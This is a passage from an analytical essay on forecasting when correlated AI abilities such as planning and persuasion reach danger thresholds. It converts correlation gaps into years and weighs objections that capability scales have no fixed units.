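To convert a gap in standard deviations into years, we have to assume how many years of progress one standard deviation represents. Suppose it is two years, a figure chosen for illustration that nobody has measured. Two abilities that we would expect to reach their danger levels together would then typically arrive about 1.7 years apart.

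In general, if $r$ is each ability's correlation with the factor and $Y$ is the number of years per standard deviation, the typical gap is $Y\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$:

| Correlation with the factor | Correlation between the two abilities | Gap if $Y$ is 2 years | Gap if $Y$ is 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
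| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |

The gap shrinks slowly as the correlation rises, and at 0.95 it is still about eleven months under the two-year assumption. For a company worried about planning, persuasion and self-modelling, the time between the first and last of the three to arrive also matters. If all three correlate with the factor at 0.8 and the residuals follow a normal distribution, that time averages 2.0 years.

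How much progress one standard deviation represents depends on which models are in the sample. The two-year assumption would be about right if models differed only in release date and were released evenly over seven years. If they were released evenly over two years, one standard deviation would equal about seven months of progress. Differences in size between models released at the same time increase the figure.

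The correlation $r$ and the number of years per standard deviation $Y$ must come from the same set of models. A wider range of models raises both. The higher correlation shrinks the gap between abilities in standard deviations, but each standard deviation then covers more years. If the residuals themselves stay the same size, these effects cancel and the gap in years doesn't change. Combining $r$ from a broad sample with $Y$ from a narrow one would therefore make the gap look too small.

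Faster progress would shorten the gap. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the two-year figure was right for the earlier period, the 1.7-year gap would now be about ten months, with a range of seven to sixteen months.

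The calculation also assumes that the two residuals are independent, so a model that is unexpectedly good at one ability is no more or less likely to be unexpectedly good at the other. If the residuals correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both abilities benefit from agentic training, the gap falls from 1.7 years to 1.2. If they correlate at −0.5, it rises to 2.1. If the clusters that Krakauer found in the residuals are real, some abilities do have correlated residuals. Some of the residual is also noise in the tests. If half its variance is noise, the real gap is 1.2 years rather than 1.7.

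Competition between companies probably narrows the gap as well. Suppose five companies are equally advanced and have independent strengths and weaknesses. Each ability then arrives when the first of the five reaches it, and the typical gap falls from 1.7 years to about 1.1. But the abilities may first appear in different companies' models, in which case no single model would have the combination yet.

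None of these figures show whether one ability is harder than another for every model, because correlations don't depend on averages. That shared difference in difficulty may matter more than what the figures do measure. Two abilities could correlate perfectly and still arrive ten years apart if one requires much more general capability before it becomes dangerous. The 1.7 years is only the spread around whatever gap this difference creates.

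The four-dimensional index suggests that the shared part can be large. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, every model since 2023 has scored above the human groups. On fluid intelligence, the researchers expect the best models to reach expert level in spring 2027. Models would therefore reach expert level in these two abilities more than three years apart. That difference is only rough, because the science tests reward broad recall, which people are bad at. Even experts with doctorates in the field scored only 43% on the chemistry questions.

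### Whether capability has a unit

The conversion treats a standard deviation as a fixed amount of ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no capability scale has fixed units like this. On a thermometer, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. With AI, we can usually tell that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

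Epoch AI's index has equal intervals only because of the curve it assumes. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve counts an increase from 27% to 50% as one unit and an increase from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve would give different distances, and we can't determine from the data which is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

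This makes the two-year assumption hard even to state, because progress that is steady on one scale is uneven on the other. Suppose three models released a year apart score 27%, 50% and 88%. The second year's gain is twice the first year's on the logistic scale (two units, up from one), but only about two thirds larger in percentage points (38, up from 23).

FrontierMath has the same problem. When the best score rose from 40% to 94%, the share of problems solved a little more than doubled, while the failure rate fell by a factor of ten. Neither ratio measures how much better the models became at mathematics.

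Lewis thinks time horizons have the same weakness, although they look more natural because minutes are a real unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes measured capability directly, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Counting doublings gives a more sensible answer, about 1.3 for that step and 8 for going from one minute to 293. But choosing doublings for that reason means picking a scale by intuition.

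Lewis is also concerned that evaluators design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test reasoning. Epoch AI's index rose faster from 2024 onwards, perhaps because models improved faster, or partly because evaluators began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. If the scale stretched, a fixed number of years per standard deviation could not be right for both periods.

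The objection weakens the general factor less than it weakens the conversion, because stretching a scale without changing the order of the models usually leaves correlations high. For example, models' scores on Epoch AI's index correlate at 0.97 with their ranks. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but interpreting the size of the difference is a problem.

We can avoid much of the problem by recording the dates when models reach particular levels of ability. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number. A company could choose a planning test and a persuasion test, set a danger level for each, and record when a model first passes each level. Stretching either scale would move the scores and the danger level together, so the dates would stay the same.

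Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report one comparison of this kind, in which the best open-weight model in cybersecurity is about level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. This compares two groups of models on one ability, but the same method would work for two abilities of one company's models. The measured gap would still depend on which levels of ability were chosen. The newsletter also reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning more than 90% of runs, though only at its base difficulty.
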